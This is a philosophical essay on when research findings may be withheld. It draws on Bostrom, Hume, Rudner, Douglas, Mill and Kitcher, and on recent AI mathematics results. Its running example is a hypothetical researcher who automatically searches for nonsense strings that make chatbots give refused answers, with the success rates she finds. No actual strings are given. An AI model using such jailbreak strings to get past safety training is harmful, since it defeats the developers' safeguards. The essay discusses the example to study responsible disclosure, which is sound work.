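# When may research findings be withheld because of their expected consequences?

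## Establishing a finding and publishing it are separate decisions

Withholding a research finding means keeping all or part of what was found from the public, temporarily or permanently. Scientists mostly publish what they discover, partly so that others can check it and build on it, but researchers in some fields routinely keep secrets. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, placed approaches to disclosure on a spectrum from full publication to none. People who discover software flaws tend to share them openly, at least after warning the company that can fix them, while researchers in biosecurity, cryptography and nuclear security are more guarded.

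In February 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers began arguing publicly about where their field belongs on that spectrum. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, had built a text-writing program called GPT-2 and withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Such programs have since become far more capable, and researchers now also argue about whether to publish what they learn about them.

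A finding here means a result that someone has evidence for, as distinct from the method, code or AI model that produced it. Some AI findings come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes one branch, mechanistic interpretability, as looking for the internal features, circuits and learned algorithms that give rise to a model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions greater assurance about how AI systems will behave as one of the practical benefits that practitioners hope for. A capability finding is a result about what AI systems can do or how to make them do more. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an AI model or a cryptographic system that an attacker could exploit.

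Much of this knowledge is dual use, meaning that it can be used to protect or to harm. The same description of a flaw can help an engineer repair it and a thief exploit it. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general danger an information hazard, which he defined as a risk of harm that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. He deliberately set aside false information, though it can also do harm. He also did not weigh the harms he catalogued against the benefits of knowing, so calling something an information hazard does not by itself mean that anyone should hide it.

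### Four decisions

Someone who asks whether a dangerous result should stay secret may be asking several things at once: whether to study a question, accept the answer, publish it, and release the tool that produced it. A hypothetical case helps separate these decisions.

Ines, a researcher, suspects that certain strings of meaningless characters will get a chatbot to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. She decides to study the question because the developers would want to know. She writes a program that searches for such strings and tries them on three chatbots, 200 times each. Two of the chatbots give the forbidden answer in about 120 of the 200 attempts, and almost never when she makes the same request without the strings. The third gives it 3 times with the strings and twice without them. Ines concludes that two chatbots have the weakness, but not that the third does,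 even though a claim about all three would make a better paper. She will wait ninety days to publish, to give the developers time to fix the weakness. She will not release the search program at all, because anyone could use it against next year's chatbots.

Her answers are yes, in part, later and no, each on separate grounds. If she now learns that a criminal group would pay a fortune for the strings, she has a new reason to wait and to lock up the program, but her 120 successes are unchanged. The danger of an opinion does not make it false, a point usually credited to David Hume.

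In *Ought Research to be Unrestricted?* (1981), the philosopher Michael Dummett distinguished the freedom to inquire from the freedom to communicate results. He argued that scientists must be able to talk to one another or progress suffers, but that inquiry does not by itself require them to be able to tell the public. The public's claim to the results needs its own support, which he thought might come from a general principle of free speech, or from the right of a society's members to knowledge that the society has gained, especially at public expense. Dummett was pessimistic about the practical effects of research and doubted that adequate safeguards were possible. He did suggest a remedy at the stage of deciding what to study, where relatively independent bodies that control state funding might discourage lines of work that look likely to turn out badly.

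Writers still treat establishing a finding and publishing it as a single decision. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) and the controversy that began in 2011 over experiments with H5N1 bird flu as evidence that dissemination may be restricted when hazards to public health are severe. Only the flu controversy was largely about what journals should print. The scientists at Asilomar were mainly deciding which experiments to run and under what precautions, so their meeting is a precedent for limiting research but a poor one for withholding results.

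Publication can also come before acceptance. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and credited crucial steps to the company's AI model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he posted files for Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof, but no human-readable version. Lean checks whether the steps prove the theorem as it was typed in, but human reviewers must judge whether that theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge did not mention any outside check of the files in his statement. He had accepted the result himself, but other mathematicians still had to decide whether to accept it, and they could do so only because he had published the files.

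Publishing a finding without releasing the tool that produced it has become common in AI-assisted mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recalls that in May 2026 the company shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The disproof came from tests of an unreleased model. Sometimes the finding and the tool are released together: Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported new results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of that model's release. In November, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described an unreleased OpenAI model that had helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported alarm among staff at both companies about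 whether such models could ever be released safely.

Establishing a finding and publishing it are often harder to separate than they are in mathematics, where a reader can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. If a company announces that its unreleased model can break into a bank, the model is a large part of the evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) still thinks the two can usually be separated. He compares AI laboratories with drug companies, which keep their synthesis routes private but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. He wants AI researchers to show the evidence behind a safety claim without handing over the means to do harm.

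### What people fear from publication

People who want to withhold findings worry about different harms, and a measure that prevents one may do nothing about another.

The most familiar is misuse by attackers. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard, in which an opponent learns something and becomes more dangerous. The opponent may need specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Sometimes a general idea is enough, because a competent developer can work out the rest, and merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try. Drawing attention to material that is already public can also do harm, because an attacker with countless options gains by learning which ones the experts worry about. If Ines cuts the strings from her paper, she removes the data, but her readers still learn that such strings exist and that a search will find them.

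A separate worry is that publishing a finding could speed up the development of dangerous technology, even if nobody intends harm. Bostrom gives the example of a country that has a large lead in weapons but can keep only about one generation beyond its rivals' level secret. Whenever it invents a new generation, its rivals advance too, so its lead stays the same and every country sooner gets weapons that make war more destructive. A capability finding that any AI company can use raises the same concern, even if they all mean well. Shevlane and Dafoe limited their analysis to direct, intentional misuse and left aside wider effects such as military instability, so a paper that looks harmless under their framework might still speed up dangerous development.

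A finding can also harm the people it describes. Dummett's example was work on IQ and its genetic determination. Such work can do harm without anyone using it to build something, because it can change what readers believe about a group and how they treat its members. Dummett also used this example to show that scientists are liable to prejudice, and the two complaints are easy to confuse. The harm a result would do is a reason to think hard about publishing it, while the claim that prejudice misled the scientists is a criticism of the result itself, which better evidence could support or refute.

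A finding can also embarrass whoever holds it. Suppose a company's own tests show that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. Bostrom counts embarrassment as a hazard, and he points out that damage to a reputation can cost a firm billions of dollars. The harm is real, but it is a different kind of reason for silence because of who benefits and who is harmed. A researcher who hides a recipe for a pathogen protects other people, while the company protects itself at the expense of patients who would act differently if they knew. Its reputation would suffer because outsiders had formed a more accurate opinion of it. The company would also be deciding whether its own interests justify the silence. A rough test is whether the reason for silence would still apply if someone else had made the discovery, as it would for the pathogen recipe but not for the company's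 embarrassment.

The U.S. government's classification order of December 2009 allowed officials to classify vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security, but prohibited them from classifying anything to conceal violations of law or administrative error, prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, or restrain competition. The April 1982 order already contained the same prohibition.

Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found that members voiced less dissent, and seemed to debate less well, once they knew that detailed transcripts would be published. That is a decent argument for letting people deliberate in private, but it has much less force once they have a result. Private companies can also argue that they owe the public less than a government does, and Navaie accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate ground for restriction,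 alongside information hazards. If that is right, a company can say openly that its reason is commercial. But a flaw in a company's own model is typically both useful to attackers and embarrassing to the company, so the company can cite the risk of attacks when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment. Navaie warns that an exception for information hazards may become "a cover for selective opacity".

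### Degrees of withholding

Most withholding is partial or temporary. The mildest form is delay, where everything is eventually published. Delay works well when someone can remove the harm in the meantime, as the developers can in Ines's case, and poorly when no fix is in prospect. In Navaie's version, researchers should immediately disclose that they are withholding something and why, then release the material once the risk has fallen or protections exist.

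Researchers can publish the paper on time but leave out details that an attacker would copy, such as the exact prompts or the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what it does). Readers can then follow the argument but cannot repeat every step.

A researcher can instead give the full material to selected readers, such as independent experts who try to reproduce the result and agree not to spread it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* discusses a more elaborate arrangement called structured access, in which trusted institutions use a sensitive system through a monitored online service that verifies who they are, logs what they do and can cut them off. Sharing the material selectively comes close to the freedom that Dummett thought inquiry needs, provided the people selected include those who can find the mistakes.

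Announcing a result without its method goes further than removing details, because outsiders then have to take the announcer's word for it. It also offers less protection than it seems to, because when the idea itself is dangerous, the announcement reveals it.

Under full silence, the most extreme form of withholding, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about, so they can't object. Navaie's "disclosure ladder" runs from full publication through redaction and controlled access to delayed release. It excludes full silence because he would require a public log of every restriction. Bostrom says clumsy attempts at suppression also often backfire, because an adversary who notices the effort infers that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

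These measures can be combined and changed over time. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to generate fake news, reasoning that defenders should study what a propagandist could do. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, the team published its research with the code, at first sent the larger model's weights only to researchers who asked by email, and released the weights to everyone several months later. Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers can release or withhold basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools separately, so each can go to different readers on a different date.

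### What consequences may still decide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists the stages of research at which the sociologist Max Weber thought a scientist's values might enter: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer, and spreading and applying the results. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of science regard the role of values as contentious only in gathering evidence and accepting answers. Almost everyone agrees that the interests of scientists, funders and society often influence which problems get studied, and that the values of journal editors and users affect what happens to the results.

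On that view, Ines may consider the likely consequences when she chooses her question, times her paper or restricts access to her program, and still judge what is true by the evidence alone. But the agreement is mostly about what does happen. It doesn't establish how likely or how grave a harm must be before it outweighs other people's claim to know, or whether she is the right person to weigh it.

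## Why harmful consequences are not evidence against a finding

When Ines learned that criminals would pay for her strings, she had no reason to revise her count of successes. David Hume stated the general rule in 1748, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. He argued there that people's actions follow from their motives as regularly as any effect follows from its cause, and he expected critics to call this doctrine a threat to religion and morality. He thought no way of arguing was more common or more blameable than this. An opinion that leads to absurdities is certainly false, he wrote, but an opinion is not certainly false "because it is of dangerous consequence". He thought such arguments do not help people discover the truth and only make an opponent look odious.

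Logicians now call this mistake an appeal to consequences. It consists of treating the good or bad effects of believing a claim as evidence for or against it. A factory owner makes it if he reasons that a chemical can't cause cancer because the plant would have to close. A parent who reasons that a vaccine must be safe because a scare would keep children from getting it makes the same mistake, even if the vaccine is safe.

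Hume wrote only that danger does not make an opinion *certainly* false. A critic could grant that and still hope that danger makes it a little less likely. Probability theory rules this out too. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The formula has no term for how good or bad it would be if H were true, or if people believed it.

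Suppose Ines tries her strings on a fourth chatbot, whose owner allows her only a few attempts. Beforehand, she thinks the strings are as likely to work on it as not. She then gets results that are four times as probable if the strings work as if they don't. Her odds rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If she then learns that a clinic relies on this chatbot to answer patients at night, she has reason to be alarmed, but the probability that the strings work is still 0.8.

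### Consequences that do count

Consequences are evidence for or against a claim when it predicts what they will be. For example, a wave of abuse after publication would refute the claim "Publishing these strings will do no harm." The abuse would refute the claim only because it contradicts the prediction, so it would be equally good evidence to someone who enjoyed it. Claims that a drug or an AI model is safe work the same way. Injured patients are evidence against a drug's safety because "safe" means, roughly, that such injuries are rare.

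Hume's remark about absurdities fits this pattern. If an opinion implies something false, the opinion is false, however people feel about the implication. But it is easy to mistake a shocking implication for an absurd one. Later in the same discussion, Hume considered the objection to his own doctrine that if every action has causes that go back to the Creator, then either no action is criminal or the Creator shares the guilt. The objector finds both conclusions absurd and impious, and infers that the doctrine is false. By Hume's rule, only the absurdity would refute it. Hume answered one half of the objection and admitted that philosophy had no satisfactory answer to the other.

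Sometimes people's belief in a claim helps make it true. If enough depositors believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The effects of the belief are then relevant to whether the claim is true. Even so, a speculator who would profit from the failure should give it the same probability as a depositor who would lose her savings.

Readers can also use the stakes to judge how far to trust whoever reports a result. Suppose the developer of the fourth chatbot would lose millions if the strings worked, and it announces that its own tests found no weakness. A reader may reasonably give the announcement little weight, since the developer might have said the same thing even if the weakness existed. In the formula, the announcement is then almost as probable if the weakness exists as if it doesn't, so it barely changes the odds. The developer's interest makes its announcement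 weaker evidence, but it is not evidence that the weakness exists.

### Why the evidence comes first

Researchers who think first about the harm a finding could do are more likely to change how hard they look for mistakes than to write that the finding is false because it is harmful. Suppose a test detects a real flaw 80 per cent of the time. A researcher who runs it once will miss 20 per cent of real flaws. Her colleague dreads finding a flaw, so he repeats the test after each positive and accepts the flaw only after three positives in a row. If the runs are independent, he will detect a real flaw only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the time. Each repetition looks like ordinary care, but he never repeats a negative. Extra checks would be sensible if a false alarm would do serious harm, but he makes them because he doesn't want the flaw to exist.

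Real evidence often leaves plenty of room for this. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes a study in which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. They published their count in 1978. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three counts differed, and the seven pathologists disagreed among themselves and settled the doubtful slides by majority vote. Their count lowered the estimated risk, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

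A pathologist who knew which answer would be costly could have let that influence their reading of a borderline slide without noticing, though Douglas did not accuse anyone of skewing the count to suit a sponsor. The usual protection is blinding, which means not telling the pathologists which dose each rat received. Blinding could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, and most of the borderline cases came from those groups.

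Where blinding fails, researchers can still control the order in which they make decisions. Ines can decide how many attempts to make and what counts as a forbidden answer before she sees any results, and think about criminals afterwards. In *Values in Science*, Douglas defends a similar order for reasoning in general, in which scientists first work out how strongly the evidence supports a claim and how much uncertainty remains, and only then use social and ethical values to help decide whether that uncertainty is acceptable.

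### Hume on truths better left untold

Hume thought that some true theories were not worth telling. In the conclusion of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he repeated that the truth of a proposition "by no means depends on its tendency to promote the interests of society". But he added in the same sentence that a man "has but a bad grace" if he delivers a theory, however true, that he must admit leads to dangerous conduct. He asked why anyone should "dig up the pestilence from the pit" where it is buried.

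This is consistent with the earlier book, where he told philosophers to give up arguments from danger altogether. There he was objecting to danger as an argument against an opinion, while here he uses it as an argument against a person's decision to announce one. He also kept the two apart when he predicted that people would respond to pernicious systems with silence "if they cannot refute them", which implies that showing a system to be dangerous does not refute it.

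The passage supports withholding less strongly than its imagery suggests. To say that someone has a bad grace is to criticise his judgement or manners, not to say that others may stop him. Hume also doubted that any truths are harmful to society. The point also served his own argument, since in the next paragraph he recommended his theory of morals as one that society would benefit from believing.

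Hume was more explicit about censorship in a dialogue near the end of the earlier *Enquiry*. Its narrator says that people who undermine the belief in divine punishment may be good reasoners but are not good citizens, because they remove a restraint on bad behaviour. He still wants the state to tolerate every principle of philosophy, because restraints on philosophers would damage the sciences and open the way to persecution on matters that most people care about more. He also thinks that philosophers' doctrines have little appeal to the public.

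That last reassurance applies to ideas that do harm by persuading people. A string that breaks a chatbot can do harm without persuading anyone, and it may take only one thief to copy it, so Hume's case for toleration can't simply be extended to Ines's strings. He also gave no way to tell how harmful a truth must be before a truthful person should withhold it.

### Inductive risk

Hume's rule seems to assume that researchers can accept a claim on the evidence and think about the stakes later. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, denied that they can. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than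 that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk: the chance of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. A short derivation shows exactly where the harm enters. Let p be the probability of the claim, L1 the loss from accepting it if it is false, and L2 the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Count a correct decision as no loss. Someone who accepts the claim has a chance of 1 − p of being wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L1. Someone who rejects it has an expected loss of p × L2. Accepting is therefore better when

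(1 − p) × L1 < p × L2

which rearranges to

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Suppose the claim that Ines's strings work on the fourth chatbot has p = 0.8, and accepting it means switching the chatbot off. The clinic has nobody else to answer patients at night. It judges that switching off a sound chatbot would be nine times as bad as leaving a weak one running, so L1 is 9, L2 is 1 and the threshold is 0.9. The expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for accepting the claim and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for rejecting it, so the clinic leaves the chatbot on. A shop uses the same chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and thinks the two mistakes equally bad. Its threshold is 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.2 for accepting the claim and 0.8 for rejecting it, so it switches the chatbot off.

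The clinic and the shop act differently, even though p is 0.8 for both. Rejecting a claim in this sense only means declining to act on it. The clinic leaves its chatbot running even though it thinks the strings probably work.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded from cases like these that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine. The evidence that it contains no active virus might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. The hypothesis does not specify who will receive the vaccine, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it for every use will serve either the vet or the doctor badly. Jeffrey thought she should instead give both the same probability that the hypothesis is true and let each decide whether to use the vaccine.

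If Jeffrey is right, Hume's rule holds, because scientists supply only p and everyone else supplies the losses. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.8 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.8, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the weightiest difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account did not look much like science. Textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities to them. Steele later revived Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgements when they communicate their results.

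### Values before the final judgement

Jeffrey's division of labour also assumes that a scientist can arrive at the probability p without first making choices that depend on the stakes. Douglas argued that this assumption often fails, because inductive risk arises when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

In the dioxin studies, toxicologists had to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats would count as a real effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm, so it tends to leave the chemical underregulated. A lax standard misses less harm, but its extra false alarms tend to lead to overregulation, which costs industry money. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million. With about 50 rats at each dose, the study could not detect one extra cancer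 per hundred rats, an effect that would matter a great deal in a population of millions.

The toxicologists then had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. Some assumed that it causes no cancer below a certain level, and others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The data fitted both assumptions. Countries that assumed a safe level set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States. Scientists had to choose between these assumptions, and so which mistakes they would rather make, before anyone could report a probability of harm.

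Douglas's distinction between two roles for values explains why a finding's danger is no reason to assign it a lower probability. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a researcher abandons an experiment because it would make animals suffer. In an indirect role, a value helps decide whether the remaining uncertainty is tolerable. Douglas accepts direct roles in choosing projects and methods, but allows social and ethical values only an indirect role when scientists judge what the evidence shows. A pathologist studying dioxin may therefore treat doubtful growths as cancers because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but must not do so because he wants dioxin banned. Douglas ended her paper by agreeing with Hempel that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is a bad argument in science as elsewhere.

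Kevin Elliott has objected that the distinction is unclear, and that it is hard to apply because scientists' reasoning is often hidden, even from themselves. In her later chapter, Douglas suggests watching how scientists respond to new evidence. A scientist who demanded strong evidence because a false alarm would do serious harm should change her mind as the uncertainty shrinks. If she never does, either she gives one kind of error extreme weight or she has treated her preference as evidence. Outsiders can use this test, though it won't catch every case.

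Brown, in *For Values in Science*, gives the most recent version of the argument against value-free science. He argues that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, so they ought to consider the predictable consequences of their errors. When those consequences include harm to people, weighing them requires social or ethical values, so those values then have a legitimate place in scientific reasoning. Brown thinks his opponents can plausibly attack only the premise that weighing the risk of error requires social and ethical values. They usually reply, following Jeffrey, that scientists can report suitably hedged results and leave the decision to others.

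One of Brown's replies is Rudner's regress: a reported probability is itself uncertain, and so is any estimate of that uncertainty. This reply seems weak, since Brown concedes that the practical importance may shrink at each step, and neither the clinic nor the shop would act differently if Ines's 0.8 were really 0.79. His appeal to earlier choices is stronger. Scientists make too many of them to hand each one over, and a policy maker who receives only the final figure can't see how the pathologists treated the borderline slides. Brown also points out that a scientist who hedges until she has committed herself to very little is of little use to people who must act. Defenders of value-free science, such as Henschen, answer that scientists in practice don't worry about uncertainty about their uncertainty. Brown replies that scientists don't usually hedge everything and defer every decision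 either.

Even if Brown is right, the value-free ideal he argues against is a broader principle than Hume's. It would keep social and ethical values out of scientific inference altogether, whereas Hume ruled out only the inference from "this would be harmful" to "this is false". A person can reject the ideal without making that inference, as Douglas does.

Some philosophers come closer to counting a finding's harmful consequences as evidence against it. Douglas reports that Brown has elsewhere warned against always giving evidence priority over values, because evidence can be faulty and value judgements can rest on careful inquiry. Janet Kourany wants science to meet sound social standards as well as standards of evidence. Douglas asks what Brown and Kourany would do with a theory that was strongly supported but morally unwelcome. Rejecting it for being unwelcome would be an appeal to consequences.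 A more defensible answer is that moral discomfort can be a reason to re-examine the theory. Feminist critics of early primatology suspected that sexist assumptions had kept researchers from seeing other explanations for their observations, and later work showed that some of the accepted views were inadequate. The critics' values helped them notice the problem, but they still needed evidence and better explanations to show that the old views were wrong.

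### Moral encroachment

Philosophers have a similar dispute about belief, including beliefs that nobody publishes or acts on. Defenders of moral encroachment hold that moral stakes can affect whether a belief is justified, even if the evidence stays the same. Their usual examples are beliefs about individuals that rest on statistics about groups. In one such case, 95 per cent of the Black people at a club one evening are staff. A guest sees a Black man near the door, concludes that he is an attendant and hands him her coat, but he is a member. Many people would believe a weather forecast that was 95 per cent reliable, but defenders of moral encroachment think the guest needed better evidence, because a mistake of this kind wrongs the man.

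In its moderate form, the view closely resembles inductive risk. The moral harm a mistake would do raises the threshold for belief but does not change the 95 per cent probability. A stronger form, which does conflict with Hume's rule, holds that moral stakes can affect even the probability that someone may justifiably assign.

One reply is that the guest misjudged her evidence. If the man was wearing a dinner jacket and the attendants were in uniform, she should never have put the probability that he was an attendant at 95 per cent. This reply can't answer every example, because a defender can always stipulate that she took everything into account. Critics can then say that she wronged him by handing him the coat, since she could have thought he was probably an attendant and still asked politely. Whether that is enough depends on whether a belief can wrong someone by itself, which philosophers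 still dispute.

The stronger view can also make injustice harder to challenge. A member who wants to challenge the club's admissions policy needs to know that the true figure is 95 per cent. If she must report a lower figure because the true one is demeaning, she loses her best evidence of the injustice. The same applies to Dummett's example of research on IQ and genetics. Philip Kitcher's doubts about that field concern whether to pursue some questions at all. When a claim about a group would do damage if it were false, there is good reason to demand strong evidence for it, but someone who reads the evidence still has to report how strong it is.

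### What remains of the rule

Under these objections, stakes may influence how researchers gather evidence, which errors they guard against and when they treat a claim as settled. The objections do not show that a claim becomes less probable because its truth would be harmful. Inductive risk alone also does not justify hiding a true result, because L1 and L2 both measure losses from mistakes. If thieves use Ines's strings, they can do so because she was right, so neither term includes that harm. It is an information hazard, and it bears on whether she should publish.

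The difference matters when someone asks for more evidence before a dangerous result is published. More trials help if the worry is that the result may be wrong, and good enough evidence will eventually raise p above any threshold below 1. But if the worry is that thieves will use a correct result, another 200 attempts can only show more clearly that the strings work. Someone who keeps asking Ines for more trials for that reason is asking her to stay silent, and should argue for silence openly. Likewise, a company that finds a dangerous result convincing may have good reasons not to publish it, but it can't honestly call the result unproven.

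## Does open publication serve the search for truth?

If a researcher misjudges a finding and keeps it secret, nobody else can tell her. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who suppress a correct opinion lose the chance to correct their own mistake, while those who suppress a wrong one lose the better understanding of the truth that comes from working out why it is wrong. He added that most opinions are partly right, so discussion can also supply what the accepted view lacks.

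Veber (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, thinks the case where the opinion is wrong matters more. His example is Zeno of Elea, an ancient Greek who argued that nothing ever moves. Zeno was certainly mistaken, but philosophers gain a lot by working out where his arguments fail. Veber infers that nobody can rule out in advance that a worthwhile argument will be found for a claim. If obviously false views deserve a hearing, views that may be true deserve one even more.

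Mill was mainly defending opinions that most people reject. People who withhold a finding usually believe it, but his dilemma still applies to them. If Ines is right about the two chatbots and tells nobody, their users go on trusting them. If she is wrong and tells only the developers, they may spend months defending against an attack that never worked, and no outsider can point out the mistake. Some knowledge is lost either way, but the dilemma doesn't establish how much, so it can't show by itself that the loss is worse than a theft or an epidemic.

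Mill also accepted that an opinion loses its protection when the circumstances make it an instigation to harm. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Newspaper readers have time to hear the dealer's side, but giving readers time to think doesn't make it any safer to publish a working method of attack.

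### How criticism removes bias

The philosopher Helen Longino has developed Mill's idea into an account of scientific objectivity. As Eigi (2012) explains in *Two Millian Arguments*, Longino starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. What the data support depends partly on a scientist's assumptions, which someone with different assumptions is more likely to notice than the scientist is. In research on sex differences, for example, one group of scientists assumed that brains come in a male and a female type, and that exposure to hormones before birth leads directly to differences in behaviour. A rival theory treated behaviour as a continuous range and held that a person's own actions partly shape the brain. Once scientists could compare the two theories, they could no longer treat the earlier assumptions as obvious.

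Ines's readers could make a similar mistake and conclude that the third chatbot is safe because her strings failed on it. A critic would ask how her program found the strings. If it searched only on the first two chatbots, the result shows that those strings don't carry over to the third, but a new search might find others that work on it. To see this, the critic needs an honest description of how the program worked, but not the program itself.

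Longino thinks a scientific community is objective to the extent that it has recognised places for criticism, shares standards for judging it, changes its views in response, and treats its members as intellectual equals. She says secrecy and the private ownership of results can keep criticism from spreading. Since objectivity comes in degrees, a secret result can be fairly reliable, but fewer people have had the chance to find its faults.

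Scientists can criticise one another without telling the public, and Dummett thought inquiry by itself needs no more than that. In *Ought Research to be Unrestricted?* he also denied that the freedom to tell the public rests on any superior rationality of individual scientists. But Longino's account suggests a problem with private criticism. Someone with a secret is likely to choose critics who share her assumptions, and a group has the most trouble noticing assumptions that all its members share. A company that shows a result only to people who build similar models may get excellent criticism of the code but none of the idea behind the test. How well selected readers can replace the public therefore depends on how much their assumptions differ from those of whoever chose them.

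### Selective silence

Withholding a single finding deprives readers of one piece of evidence, but if many researchers withhold findings because of what they found, readers can end up with a false belief even if every paper they read is sound.

Suppose scientists complete 20 equally good studies of a claim, and ten support it while ten contradict it. The researchers whose results contradict the claim worry about the effects of publishing them, and half never do. Readers then see ten studies for the claim and five against it.

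Bayes' theorem shows how badly this could mislead them. Suppose the studies are independent, each favourable result is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and each opposing result is twice as probable if the claim is false. All 20 studies together multiply the odds on the claim by

2¹⁰ / 2¹⁰ = 1

so a reader who starts at even odds should stay there. The 15 published studies multiply them by

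2¹⁰ / 2⁵ = 32

The reader takes the published studies at face value, as readers usually do, and becomes 97 per cent sure of a claim that would be 50 per cent likely on the full evidence.

The damage comes from choosing whether to publish based on the result. If half the researchers on each side had stayed silent, readers would have seen five studies against five. They would have had less evidence, but the odds would still have been even. Readers could also correct for the gap if they knew that half the opposing studies were missing, but researchers who withhold studies seldom disclose how many. So a rule about withholding does less damage to the evidence if it applies regardless of the conclusion. For example, researchers could agree to leave the exact strings out of every paper on chatbot attacks, whether the attack worked or failed.

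Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, use a similar example to show how a false consensus could form. Professors' opinions may already reach their colleagues in this lopsided way. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports a 2021 survey of 470 professors about ten controversial conclusions. For each conclusion, some professors were completely certain it was true and others that it was false. Those more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. A student who judged opinion in the field by what professors said aloud would probably underestimate how many accepted these conclusions. The survey doesn't show which side is right. It also covered opinions rather than finished studies, so it doesn't measure how many results are missing from the journals.

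### When free inquiry does not correct itself

Mill's defence works only if better evidence tends to win when ideas compete. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks this is true of some subjects and false of others. In *Constraints on Free Inquiry* (2001), he considers research into whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to some desirable role. Such research might ask whether women lack the competitive drive for senior jobs, or whether some racial minorities have a genetic disposition to lower intelligence. In his example, people used to believe such claims openly, and this helped make the group worse off. Most people now reject them in public, but traces of the belief remain.

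He first supposes that the possible results have unequal effects. If people take the research to support the old belief, the belief revives. Governments then cut programmes that help the group, and its members lose confidence or feel that others despise them. If the research counts against the old belief, little changes, because people who half believe it continue to do so.

Some invented numbers make the consequence plain. Put the group's loss from the bad outcome at 10 and its gain from the good outcome at 0, and let q be the probability that society takes the research to support the old belief. The expected result for the group is

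q × (−10) + (1 − q) × 0 = −10q

The group loses on average whenever q is above zero, and it can never gain.

Kitcher then explains why q may be high. Prejudice leads people to overrate the evidence for the old belief. The questions are also so difficult that the research will probably be indecisive, and a careful reader would then give the old belief a probability of about 0.5. If the prejudice is strong enough, most people will treat the same evidence as close to proof. The research will then have hurt people who were already worse off and made the public more confident in the old belief without good reason. Kitcher holds that we shouldn't do what we can expect to harm the worst off, so he concludes that scientists ought not to pursue this research.

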